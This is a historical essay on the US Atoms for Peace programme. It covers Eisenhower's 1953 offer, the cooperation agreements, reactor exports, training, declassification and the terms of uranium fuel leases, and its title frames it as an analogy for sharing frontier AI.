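# Atoms for Peace: how the United States shared nuclear technology in return for safeguards, and whether frontier AI could be shared the same way

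## From nuclear secrecy to Eisenhower's offer

Atoms for Peace was a United States policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully and accepted checks on that promise. President Dwight D. Eisenhower launched it in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Over the following years, the United States offered reactors, fuel, training and technical information. The policy led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and less directly to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Some recipients also used the help for weapons work, most visibly India, which exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Scholars still disagree about whether the policy slowed or sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

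A similar bargain is now conceivable for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A country that leads in AI could let others use its models while keeping control of them. How far the nuclear case can guide such an offer depends on the details of that case, starting with the fact that reactors and bombs use the same materials.

### Reactors, bombs and the material they share

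About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are isotopes, versions of the same element with different atomic weights. When a neutron hits a U-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, giving off heat and two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a reactor, operators hold this chain reaction steady with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Scientists in Chicago first did this on 2 December 1942, and the US Department of Energy (2013) reproduces the instrument trace from that day. It shows neutron intensity rising and levelling off while the rods still held the reaction back. When the rods were further out, the intensity climbed exponentially, then dropped sharply as a rod went back in.

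A power station uses the heat to make steam that drives a turbine. A research reactor is much smaller and generates no electricity. It supplies neutrons for experiments, training and making radioactive isotopes for medicine and farming.

Most reactors also need a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons split U-235 far more readily. Ordinary water works as a moderator but absorbs so many neutrons that natural uranium cannot keep the reaction going in it. Reactors that use ordinary water therefore need enriched uranium, with the share of U-235 raised to a few per cent, and their buyers have to find somebody to enrich it. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium.

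A bomb uses the same reaction without restraining it, and it needs much more concentrated material. One way to get that material is to keep enriching uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent U-235, but bomb designers prefer nearer 90. The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also sustains a chain reaction, so any reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel makes some. Extracting the plutonium takes reprocessing, in which chemists dissolve the used fuel and separate its contents. Doing this on an industrial scale requires large plants. The main building of one American plant was more than 1,000 feet long, according to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*. Specialists call U-235 and plutonium fissile materials, and either can serve as the core of a weapon.

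American industry was well aware of this. Hewlett and Holl write in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that in 1952 Charles A. Thomas, the president of the Monsanto Chemical Company, suggested to Eisenhower that private firms build reactors to sell electricity to the public and produce plutonium for weapons. Six years earlier, Thomas had helped write the report that made this overlap between civilian and military uses the starting point of American policy.

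### From international ownership to a legal wall

During the war President Franklin Roosevelt kept the bomb project so secret that Vice-President Harry Truman knew nothing of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, some insiders already doubted that secrecy could last. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to plan for international control, and the defence officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant came to agree. They reasoned that other countries would soon be able to build bombs, and an arms race seemed more dangerous than a shared authority.

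Early in 1946 the secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary, to work out how such control might work. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the writing. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". It opposed letting any country develop atomic power on its own, since even a mainly peaceful programme might yield material for bombs, and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to manage nuclear activities worldwide. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, supplied a central idea, which was to control the uranium mines and hand out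 the ore in small amounts for peaceful uses only, according to a history from Y-12, a nuclear plant in Tennessee.

Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that this carried risk for the United States. Part of the American monopoly was knowledge, from pure theory to workshop know-how, and they accepted that sharing any of it could help a rival build a bomb sooner.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it stricter. Under the Baruch plan, the new authority could impose sanctions even for minor breaches, and major ones would go to a new Security Council in which no country held a veto. The United States, which then had nine bombs, would keep them until a reliable system of control and inspection was in place. The Soviet Union, four years into its own bomb programme, saw this as a scheme to freeze the American lead. Its delegate, Andrei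 Gromyko, wanted the American bombs destroyed before a less intrusive control body was created. He also refused to put any branch of the Soviet economy under foreign control. Neither government would disarm or accept inspection first, and the talks broke down.

Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946 without waiting for the outcome. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all nuclear facilities and fissile material in the country. Information about weapons, fissile material or nuclear energy became "restricted data". Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) explains that such information was "born classified", meaning that it was secret from the moment it existed and only the commission could release it. In practice the law also stopped exports of nuclear material and technology. It shut out Britain and Canada, which had contributed people and knowledge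 to the bomb project and had wartime promises of a share in the results. The United States also tried to buy up the world's uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into fissile material.

The controls extended even to radioactive materials for research. In 1949 the commission let Norway have a radioactive form of iron for research, over the objection of one commissioner, Lewis Strauss. Four years later Strauss, by then chairman, was still asking whether the Norwegians had ever sent a report.

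Secrecy did not keep the bomb from other countries for long. Some American planners had expected the Soviet Union to need a generation to build one, but it tested a nuclear device in August 1949, with help from espionage. Britain followed in 1952. By then secrecy was also holding back American industry, because manufacturers and power companies wanted to build reactors and the law forbade them to own one.

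### The search for something hopeful to say

Eisenhower learned of the first full-scale test of a hydrogen device a week after he won the election of November 1952, when an Atomic Energy Commission official brought a top-secret memorandum to his golf club in Georgia. The explosion had a force of more than ten million tons of TNT, about 500 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and destroyed the island used for the test.

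Three months later the new president read a study by a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer. The panel saw little prospect of a settlement with Moscow and worried about a surprise attack that could knock out a whole country. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) quotes its estimate that the Soviet Union would need perhaps as few as 600 bombs, or perhaps 15,000, to wreck the American economy beyond recovery. The wide range shows how little anyone knew, but the panel thought the Soviet Union might be only a few years from having 600. Its first recommendation was "a policy of candor toward the American people", with actual figures on weapons and rates of growth.

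Eisenhower both liked and distrusted the idea. He thought a better-informed public might be a step towards peace, but that secrecy kept the Russians off balance. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, thought frankness would frighten people. C. D. Jackson, a former magazine executive, worked on a speech for what the White House called Operation Candor, but his drafts all turned into accounts of mass death. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a far more powerful weapon that drew part of its force from hydrogen fusion. A plan for seven television programmes then leaked to the press, and by October reporters had declared the operation over.

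Meanwhile, on 10 September, a White House aide passed on to Strauss and Jackson Eisenhower's suggestion that the United States and the Soviet Union each turn over "X Kilograms of fissionable material" to the United Nations for peaceful uses. Strauss was cool at first. He questioned what good it would do if both sides kept plenty for bombs, and how anyone would protect the donated material from seizure. In a secret reply a week later, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, Strauss (1953) granted that the idea deserved study but judged it impractical while the size of Soviet stocks remained so uncertain.

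Strauss then worked out his own version. All uranium and thorium mines would close for ten years. Each country would shut down its plutonium-producing reactors, except one for making research isotopes, and would deliver a fixed amount of fissile material every month to a world authority. The authority would store it as a very dilute solution in underground tanks, perhaps on Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, so that a thief would have to carry off an enormous volume of liquid to make one bomb. Strauss intended the pool to lock material away, but Eisenhower, as Hewlett and Holl observe, turned it into a source of supply.

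### What the speech proposed

Much of the address is left over from Candor. Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, told the General Assembly that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions and that its stockpile had far more explosive power than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He said that the American monopoly had ended years before, that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others", and that no lead in numbers of weapons could prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

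Eisenhower proposed that the "governments principally involved", including the Soviet Union, jointly contribute ordinary uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. They would settle the ratio of their contributions in private talks. The agency would store and guard the material in a "bank" that scientists could make practically immune to sudden seizure. Its more important task would be to allocate the material to agriculture, medicine and other peaceful uses, above all generating electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world".

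Eisenhower listed four aims for any plan put before Congress. It should first encourage research into peaceful uses and guarantee researchers the material they needed, second begin to shrink the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, third show all peoples that the great powers cared more about human hopes than about armaments, and fourth open a new channel for talks. Only the second aim is arms control in the strict sense, and Eisenhower conceded that early contributions would be small.

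Eisenhower deliberately left out the powers of ownership and punishment that Baruch had proposed for an international authority in 1946. The new agency would hold only what governments chose to give it, and nobody would have to open a mine or factory to inspectors first. Eisenhower said the plan's "great virtue" was that it could start without the suspicions that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection and control.

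Eisenhower also asked for less in the speech than its reputation suggests. He did not ask countries to promise not to pursue atomic weapons, though Distillations describes the speech as an offer of knowledge in exchange for that promise. He also did not mention inspecting the countries that would receive the material. The pledge of peaceful use came in August 1954, when Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to allow exports.

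### Why the administration made the offer

The Eisenhower Presidential Library says the president felt morally obliged to warn the world, which is plausible given the long effort to make Operation Candor less gloomy. Other motives are just as well documented.

One aim of the offer was arms control, on terms that favoured the United States. It had far more fissile material than the Soviet Union, so it could contribute to a shared pool and keep its lead, while large Soviet contributions would cut into the stock Moscow needed for a decisive attack. Eisenhower and his staff called this "Baruch by the backdoor", according to NuclearPolicy101. Strauss pointed out a technical weakness to the president. A hydrogen bomb needs only a fraction of the fissile material that a fission bomb needs for the same explosive force, so once Moscow had mastered it, a pool would delay the threat only briefly. Eisenhower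 went ahead anyway. As late as 1956 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was telling Congress that the programme's main attraction was to keep the Soviet Union from amassing enough material for a completely devastating attack.

Strauss had also insisted that any proposal must benefit the United States even if the Soviet Union rejected it. An offer of cheap power to poor countries met that test, because staying out would hurt the Soviet Union politically. The offer was also defensive, since Soviet engineers would soon be able to provide peaceful nuclear help themselves. American officials feared that the Soviets would win a huge propaganda victory, especially in the developing world, if the United States was still refusing to export anything.

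Eisenhower also had to consider US allies. He waited until he had met the British and French leaders in Bermuda before seeking an invitation to speak at the United Nations. Winston Churchill raised concerns about the speech there but eventually approved it with minor changes, according to the Eisenhower Foundation. Britain and Canada were also becoming commercial rivals. In a history of its foreign assistance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists their competition, along with Soviet weapons advances, among the pressures that led to the new policy.

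It is less clear whether the need for uranium helped motivate Eisenhower's offer. In late 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission had assured supplies of ore for only half the capacity of its expanding production plants, so the United States had good reason to please countries that mined uranium. But the explicit statement of this motive cited by the Arms Control Association comes from the export policy of March 1955, more than a year after Eisenhower's speech.

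Another motive may have been to draw attention away from the American arsenal. In October 1953, while Jackson was assembling the speech, Eisenhower approved a defence strategy that cut overall spending, relied on "massive atomic capability" and treated nuclear weapons as being as available for use as other munitions. The stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during his eight years as president. The peaceful atom gave the government something else to talk about and helped reassure European allies who feared a nuclear war on their soil. The dates alone don't show whether Eisenhower meant it as cover, but the two policies advanced together, and the promised reduction in stockpiles never happened.

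Nearly all of this planning focused on the Soviet arsenal. Eisenhower warned the General Assembly that nuclear knowledge might reach every country, yet he and Strauss worried mainly about theft from the pool and gave no thought to the plutonium that recipients would make in their own reactors. When private talks opened in March 1954, Soviet officials asked how the United States could hope to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by helping other countries build power reactors, when every reactor would produce more plutonium. The administration had no answer ready, and five months later Congress opened the way to nuclear exports.

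## What the United States gave: agreements, reactors, training and information

When Eisenhower signed the new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954, he told Americans that it would eventually relieve taxpayers of the cost of commercial atomic energy (Eisenhower, 1954, *Statement by the President*). The act also replaced a near-total ban on American nuclear exports with a procedure for other governments to follow. A country signed an agreement, ordered a reactor from an American company, sometimes got help paying for it, sent people to the United States for training and received a large number of technical reports. The United States placed strict conditions on uranium and much looser ones on knowledge.

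### The agreement

Under section 123 of *Public Law 703* (1954), the United States could not export a reactor, supply its fuel or share secret reactor data until the recipient had signed an agreement for cooperation. The recipient had to guarantee that it would maintain the security safeguards set out in the agreement, and that it would not use any material it received for atomic weapons, research on them or any other military purpose. It also had to guarantee that it would not pass the material, or any secret data, to unauthorised people or outside its jurisdiction unless the agreement allowed it.

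The president then had to determine in writing that the agreement would promote American security and carry no unreasonable risk to it. After that, the agreement had to remain before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for 30 days while Congress was in session. Section 123 is still law and appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Cooperation with other nations*.

The guaranty against military use that Congress required covered only the material a country received. It did not cover plutonium the country might make in an imported reactor, or what its engineers learned by running one. Individual agreements could go further.

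### Ordering a reactor and paying for it

A government with an agreement could order a reactor from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer needed an export licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which could grant one only under the terms of the agreement. The AEC left sales to industry and supplied services itself only where no company did. In April 1957 the State Department and AEC (1957) reviewed the programme for the National Security Council, the president's senior committee on foreign and defence policy. They reported that about a dozen American companies were offering research reactors for export, and eight more sold design, engineering or construction services.

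At first the recipient was supposed to pay for everything. The *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) estimated that a research reactor would cost between $100,000 and several million dollars to build, and up to several hundred thousand dollars a year to run. The recipient would also pay for making the fuel elements. The AEC would lease the enriched uranium to the recipient, which had to accept inspection.

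The National Security Council (1955) debated on 10 March 1955 whether to give away some nuclear materials and equipment. Treasury and budget officials, with Strauss's support, wanted a rule that the United States would sell or lease them except in "exceptionally compelling circumstances". Rowland Hughes, the budget director, feared that foreign governments would all ask for handouts. Eisenhower asked him sharply whether he thought corporals would be negotiating a reactor deal with a country like Colombia. The council then rewrote the rule to allow gifts wherever a sale or lease did not best serve American interests.

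According to a progress report on the first half of 1958, the United States had committed eight reactor grants of $350,000 each, to Austria, Belgium, Nationalist China, Greece, Israel, Italy, West Germany and Sweden. Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, circulated the report that year in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

Power reactors cost far more, and the government mostly offered credit for them. By early 1957 no country had asked the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, for a power-reactor loan, and the government had budgeted nothing for grants. The first big offer went to Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European countries. It was still under negotiation in mid-1958 and included up to $135 million in long-term credit towards plants with a total capacity of a million kilowatts.

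### Six objectives, and the count in 1957

At the March 1955 meeting the council also adopted the policy paper that guided the programme until December 1957, NSC 5507/2. It had six objectives:

- to keep the United States ahead in civilian atomic energy, above all in power
- to help non-communist countries develop it quickly too
- to bind the "free world" more closely together
- to keep the Soviet Union from turning the peaceful atom to its own advantage
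- to secure American supplies of uranium and other source materials
- to stop anyone diverting fissile material from peaceful uses

Four of the six concern American standing or supplies, the second concerns what recipients would gain, and the last concerns weapons. By 1957 the State Department and AEC thought the last one was too narrow because it covered only material that the United States provided. They considered it at least as important to prevent the diversion of material that recipients produced with American help. Soviet officials had raised this problem three years earlier.

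Officials also planned the programme's publicity around weapons tests. The draft of the Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (January 1955) proposed releasing news about the peaceful atom before and after big weapons stories, to reduce attention to them. Its calendar listed the Nevada tests alongside events such as the opening of a reactor school. For press releases at least, the draft is better evidence that officials wanted to distract from weapons than the timing of Eisenhower's speech is. Eisenhower also asked for a nuclear-powered merchant ship that could sail around the world as "a travelling showcase", and ordered work on it in October 1956.

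The State Department and AEC reported that the United States had negotiated 43 agreements for cooperation by February 1957, but they listed only 41, made up of research-reactor agreements with 33 countries and power-reactor agreements with eight. Some of these had not taken effect. Costa Rica signed in May 1956, but its agreement was still not in effect two years later. Lay counts only agreements in effect, and gives 41 for mid-1958, of which 29 were for research and 12 covered power. These were with 39 countries and West Berlin.

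The reactor figures also contain a discrepancy. The 1957 review said that 12 countries had ordered 16 research reactors from six American makers, but its table lists the 16 reactors under only ten countries plus West Berlin. Twelve of the reactors were for Western Europe, two for Japan and one each for Brazil and Venezuela. No country in Africa, the Middle East or the rest of Asia had ordered one, though Eisenhower had aimed his offer above all at regions short of electricity. By mid-1958 American companies had built or contracted to build 25 research reactors in 16 countries, and six of them were in use.

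### Training

The planners of 1954 thought no country could realistically build a power reactor without trained people. The main school for training them opened in March 1955 at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The plan for the first course allowed up to 20 foreign students, who would spend about seven months on lectures, laboratory work and practice with reactors and their components. Tuition was about $500. The AEC made the final choice of students, and applicants from South America, the Mediterranean and Asia could expect some preference.

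By February 1957 the school, working with two universities, had produced 162 graduates, 116 of them from 34 foreign countries. The school had enrolled 328 foreigners in its first seven courses by June 1958.

The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies, in Tennessee, ran a narrower four-week course on using radioisotopes in research, medicine and industry. Applicants needed English and the equivalent of a bachelor's degree. Foreigners had attended since 1949, and a course that began in September 1956 had 15 Americans and 15 foreigners from 13 countries. Because demand was so high, the AEC raised the number of places on each course from 32 to 48. By June 1958, 255 foreigners had trained there.

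Foreign researchers could also join a group at an American laboratory or university for six to eighteen months, and doctors could tour cancer hospitals. The University of Puerto Rico ran a centre for Latin Americans, but most of the centre's first 50 or so students were Puerto Rican.

Trainees or their sponsors usually paid for travel and living costs. The 1954 plan required an agreement for cooperation before work on an American-fuelled reactor could begin, but it did not require one to attend a training course.

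### Declassification and the Geneva conference

In February 1955 Strauss said that the United States was providing interested countries with "200 linear feet of books" (National Security Council, 1955). Each of these technical libraries held about 10,000 AEC reports, 28 bound volumes of the commission's nuclear energy series, abstracts of some 50,000 other reports and articles, and a card index. The same collection was open to readers in 42 American libraries. In return, the United States asked only for the recipient's own official unclassified papers. Poland and Honduras had received libraries by mid-1958, though neither had signed an agreement for cooperation.

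The supply of such documents depended on how fast the AEC could release them. Congress had told it to keep reviewing restricted data and to declassify whatever it could publish without undue risk. The historian John Krige reports in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* that the commission had reviewed 25,000 technical reports by February 1956. It declassified about a third of them and opened about a quarter to industrial engineers with a limited clearance.

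The United States, Britain and Canada took a much larger step in December 1956, when they revised their joint secrecy rules. The AEC would release all the information essential to designing, building and operating civilian power reactors, and aimed to finish by 1 April 1957. Before the revision, full cooperation on power reactors had required special security arrangements, and only three countries had agreements in effect that allowed them to exchange secret information. The State Department and AEC welcomed the change partly because it would speed up negotiations with other countries.

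The most public release of information came in Geneva in August 1955, at a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to Krige, Strauss had suggested the conference in December 1953 for its propaganda value among scientists. Isidor Rabi, the Nobel laureate who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, helped turn it into a serious technical meeting. After talks with the British, power reactors became the main subject, with an exhibition that would also serve as a trade fair. The August date gave the British and Americans time to declassify papers for the conference.

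Hundreds of engineers and scientists at the conference learned how reactors worked, and Soviet and American researchers discussed the subject fairly openly for the first time since the war. Some physicists were unimpressed by the science, and one Swiss participant wrote to a colleague that the programme was "nothing very interesting". The State Department and AEC called the conference the greatest concrete accomplishment of Atoms for Peace so far.

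The United States could not take back the training and information it gave. An engineer who has learned to run a reactor still knows how after the fuel stops coming, and can teach others, and anyone can copy a published report. Fuel is easier to control because a reactor uses it up, so the owner has to keep returning to the supplier, who can count what it has delivered and refuse the next load.

When the AEC published information, it gave up legal control of it, along with any practical control. Recipients had to guarantee that they would not pass on restricted data, but a report stopped being restricted data once the AEC declassified it. They also had to pledge against military use, but that pledge covered only materials.

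The United States was also prepared to share knowledge that went beyond running reactors. Congress had allowed the AEC to give partners secret data on producing fissile material, though never on designing weapons. By early 1957 the AEC was planning a conference in Brussels on reprocessing used fuel. A year later the United States had agreed to advise 12 European countries on a pilot reprocessing plant at Mol, in Belgium. To make a bomb, a country would still need used fuel and a plant to process it. But the knowledge shortened the work for a country that had both, and the United States could not take it back.

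### What the United States learned in return

Krige argues that sharing also served as surveillance, and he describes the Geneva conference as both a window and a probe. In his account, openness and security were "two sides of the same coin" because scientists who exchanged results also learned what the other side could do and could guess what it was leaving out.

His clearest evidence comes from before Atoms for Peace. From 1947 the AEC sent small quantities of radioisotopes to foreign researchers, who had to submit a progress report every six months, publish their results where possible and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit their laboratories. These conditions let American scientists check how recipients were using the isotopes.

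Krige also cites a 1950 report to the State Department by a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. In a classified appendix, the panel recommended that American scientists use international congresses and personal contacts to gather scientific intelligence informally, without arousing suspicion.

Later records suggest the arrangement worked much as Krige describes. By early 1957, foreign visitors had made more than 1,200 unclassified visits to AEC sites, and the United States had sent over 300 people on technical missions to more than 50 countries. The AEC also kept scientific representatives in London, Paris, Buenos Aires, Tokyo and Chalk River, Canada. Lay's 1958 report described their work as especially useful for "evaluating the technical progress in many countries".

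Americans could not see everything, especially in the Soviet Union, which was still turning US visitors away from its large nuclear power stations in April 1958. Influencing a programme was also much harder than observing it. The State Department and AEC noted in 1957 that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to depend too closely on the United States. Both seemed to be planning their own or uncontrolled sources of nuclear material.

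France's agreement with the United States, which covered research and power, dated from November 1956. By mid-1958 Washington knew that France had started up a pilot enrichment plant and had reportedly completed a plant to separate plutonium. Neither the agreement nor the close contact between the two countries had stopped France from building them.

### Cheap power, expected and delivered

Most recipients had hoped for electricity. The State Department and AEC acknowledged in 1957 that many countries, especially developing ones, had at first seen atomic energy as an immediate route to a more abundant and healthy life.

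At a National Security Council meeting in February 1955, Eisenhower's special assistant, Robert Cutler, called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that lacked the technology to use it. But John Foster Dulles said the United States had been offering the world this great boon for more than a year and would be in serious trouble if the offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". Eisenhower thought a country could train its staff while the reactor was being built. He said atomic power might be uneconomic in the United States for some time but could already pay in the Andes, or in Paris, where he had heard that coal cost $62 a ton. He told the council to stress the positive side.

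Two years later, the council learned that neither Western Europe nor Japan had yet put a reactor into operation purely to generate power. American companies operating abroad had awarded contracts for three power reactors in Latin America, but the governments had not yet negotiated the agreements that the exports required. The United States had not shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any single country. The State Department and AEC described the first phase of the programme as "political rather than technical". In poorer countries, they now concentrated on teaching basic science, setting up laboratories and promoting isotopes in medicine and farming.

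Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, added a dissent to the 1957 review. He predicted that only one reactor, the government-backed plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, would be producing large amounts of industrial electricity in the United States by 1960. He argued that if the world needed atomic power, the government should build several large reactors of different types at once instead of waiting for private companies to go first, as the AEC had so far preferred.

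In 1958 the AEC aimed to make nuclear power competitive in friendly foreign countries within five years and in the United States within ten. Conventional electricity cost more abroad, so nuclear plants could compete there sooner. Building plants abroad would also give American engineers experience at less cost to the US government. Recipients would therefore help develop technology that many of them had expected to receive ready-made.

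Large sales abroad finally came the following year. The State Department reported that an American company had won a contract in Italy and that British companies had sold one reactor each to Italy and Japan. All three sales were to industrial countries. Ecuador, one of the Andean countries where Eisenhower had thought atomic power might be economical, had by then been promised equipment for teaching people to use radioisotopes.

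## Who owned the fuel: leases, sales and recovery

The United States gave other countries reports and training outright, but at first it only leased them uranium. Turkey was the first country to accept these terms. On 3 May 1955, officials initialled its agreement for cooperation, the first under the new Atomic Energy Act. Eisenhower called this a historic occasion in his *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* (1955). The AEC would lease Turkey up to 6 kilograms of U-235, out of 100 kilograms that Eisenhower had approved for research abroad. The two governments signed on 10 June, according to the State Department's *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses, agreement between United States and Turkey* (1955).

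Other countries got the same terms. Israel signed its *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1955) that July. It could hold up to 6 kilograms of U-235 at a time, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. The Dutch agreement, published in the government's treaty series, Tractatenblad (1955), set the same limit. Israel had to return used fuel to the AEC without altering its form or content. When the agreement expired after five years, Israel had to ship back all remaining leased fuel at its own expense.

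The rule about used fuel partly closed the gap the 1954 act had left over plutonium made in imported reactors, because plutonium formed in leased fuel would return to the United States with the fuel.

### Why 20 per cent

In 1954 the National Security Council asked for reactor fuel "not of weapons quality", but nobody had defined the phrase. Atomic Energy Commission staff tried to define it that year in a secret draft, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. They estimated that uranium enriched to less than about 5 per cent could not explode in any quantity. Los Alamos advised that 10 per cent uranium was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Between 10 and 20 per cent, the risk depended on the amount. The staff thought about 31 kilograms of 20 per cent uranium might in theory yield one small weapon, though only with "the utmost ingenuity".

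Six kilograms of U-235 at 20 per cent enrichment comes to 30 kilograms of uranium, so the limit in the agreements was probably based on this estimate. But the agreements also allowed extra fuel to keep a reactor running while used fuel cooled or was in transit. American planners assumed that this would triple the amounts they had to commit.

A 10 per cent ceiling on enrichment would have been safer but would have made the reactors worse. American research reactors commonly used uranium enriched to 93 per cent. A similar reactor with 20 per cent fuel needed only 20 to 25 per cent more U-235, whereas one with 10 per cent fuel might need two or three times as much. Lower enrichment also had a security drawback, because fuel with more uranium-238 produces more plutonium. In the staff's calculations for a large 30-megawatt reactor, switching from 93 to 20 per cent fuel raised plutonium production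 from at most a few hundredths of a gram a day to 0.6 grams. Most of the reactors on offer were far smaller and would make much less.

### What Japan paid

Japan signed its first lease on 23 November 1956. The *Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material* (1956), in The World and Japan Database, covers about 10 kilograms of uranium containing 2 kilograms of U-235. The fuel was for a small research reactor at Tokai-mura that ran on uranium dissolved in liquid.

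Japan hired an American contractor to prepare the fuel from uranium that the AEC supplied. An analyst acceptable to both governments then measured its enrichment. Japan took delivery at an American port and from then on was responsible for any loss, whatever the cause. It had to return everything by 30 September 1960 and pay for shipping both ways and for reprocessing in the United States.

Japan paid two charges for the uranium itself. One was a use charge of 4 per cent a year on the fuel's initial value. The other covered consumption, and equalled the difference between the value of the uranium Japan received and the value of what it sent back. The AEC used the same price list for both valuations, so a later change in prices would not affect the bill.

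The price was the one in force when the fuel was transferred to Japan. In August 1955, Strauss announced a price of $25 per gram of contained U-235, according to a newspaper report from Geneva in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. The United States cut this to about $16 in November 1956, days before Japan signed. The new price was also per gram of U-235, not per gram of uranium. The American Presidency Project's *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available*, from July 1957, values 100,000 kilograms of U-235 at about $1.7 billion at the November prices, or $17 a gram.

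Japan's 2,000 grams of U-235 were therefore worth about $32,000, and the use charge came to $1,280 a year, or $3,840 over three full years. If Japan had returned the fuel with 100 grams of U-235 used up, it would have owed roughly another $1,600, or slightly more because the AEC valued less enriched uranium at a lower rate. By comparison, the AEC's staff had estimated that a somewhat larger reactor of the same type would cost about $300,000, not counting the building. The use charge was in effect interest on the value of the fuel, and it was too small to give Japan much reason to return the fuel early.

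The deadline for returning fuel was also easy to move. Japan's second lease, signed in May 1957, also required it to return the fuel by 30 September 1960. Five weeks before that date, the two governments exchanged letters extending the deadline to 1968.

### Plutonium at $12 a gram

Under the terms of November 1956, the United States would buy the plutonium that formed in fuel it had supplied, at $12 a gram. It would pay $15 a gram for uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors can make from thorium. The offer gave reactor operators some income from a material few of them could use, and it let the United States get plutonium out of other countries without demanding it.

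Japan's first lease gave it no credit for plutonium, because its small reactor would produce so little. The Japanese ambassador had the AEC confirm in writing that this would not set a precedent. A 1960 Dutch lease did include a credit, which the AEC set according to the plutonium's value as reactor fuel. The Netherlands would receive nothing if reprocessing cost more than the recovered material was worth.

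The price made sense for a power company but could hardly influence a government that wanted a bomb. Two kilograms of separated plutonium, enough to call for the strictest protection under later IAEA security guidelines, would have sold for $24,000.

The offer also made some in Japan suspicious of the United States. Critics objected that the two countries' 1958 agreement did not explicitly guarantee that the United States would keep plutonium from Japanese reactors out of its weapons. Eisenhower had already promised this publicly, but the critics wanted it in the agreement, and an amendment added it.

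### From lease to sale, and from 20 to 90 per cent

The original limits did not last long. In February 1956 Eisenhower made 20,000 kilograms of U-235 available for use abroad, and in July 1957 he added 29,800. With 200 kilograms from earlier allocations, the total reached 50,000 kilograms, 500 times the amount set aside for the first research reactors. Foreign governments could now buy or lease the fuel, while American companies could still only lease it.

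The larger quantities were mainly for power reactors. A utility borrowing money for a plant had to show that it would have fuel for decades, so the United States began to include long-term supply commitments in its agreements. Euratom also secured title to the enriched uranium it bought. The United States still had a treaty promise of peaceful use, but it no longer owned the material.

In 1958 the AEC also relaxed the limit on enrichment. It agreed to supply highly enriched uranium for research reactors with up to 8 kilograms of U-235 in the core, and for materials-testing reactors, but the recipient first had to accept comprehensive safeguards. Denmark was expected to be the first country to benefit, with fuel enriched to 90 per cent for its DR-2 reactor. The two governments signed the necessary amendment, *Atomic energy, cooperation for civil uses, agreement between United States and Denmark*,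 on 26 June 1958, and it took effect in September. Japan and Euratom soon had similar terms.

The AEC's staff had made the engineering case for the change four years earlier, when they pointed out that more enriched fuel gives a stronger supply of neutrons from a smaller and cheaper reactor. But the safety argument for the original limit had depended on low enrichment. The staff had estimated that a small weapon would need about one-fifteenth as much material with fully enriched uranium as with 20 per cent uranium. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (1965) includes a March 1960 lease of about 5 kilograms of U-235, at roughly 90 per cent enrichment, for a research reactor at Petten. That is less U-235 than Turkey's 1955 limit, but the later IAEA guidelines require the strictest protection for 5 kilograms of U-235 in fresh,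 highly enriched fuel.

Jessica Varnum, a nonproliferation researcher, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2013 that the United States had distributed more than 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under Atoms for Peace and related programmes. The Soviet Union exported more than 11 tonnes under a similar programme.

### What title was worth

The leases gave the United States a strong legal claim to the fuel but little physical control over it. The Dutch lease of 1960 required the Netherlands to pay for the uranium within 60 days if it could not return fuel because of "loss, theft, or total destruction". The use charge would then stop.

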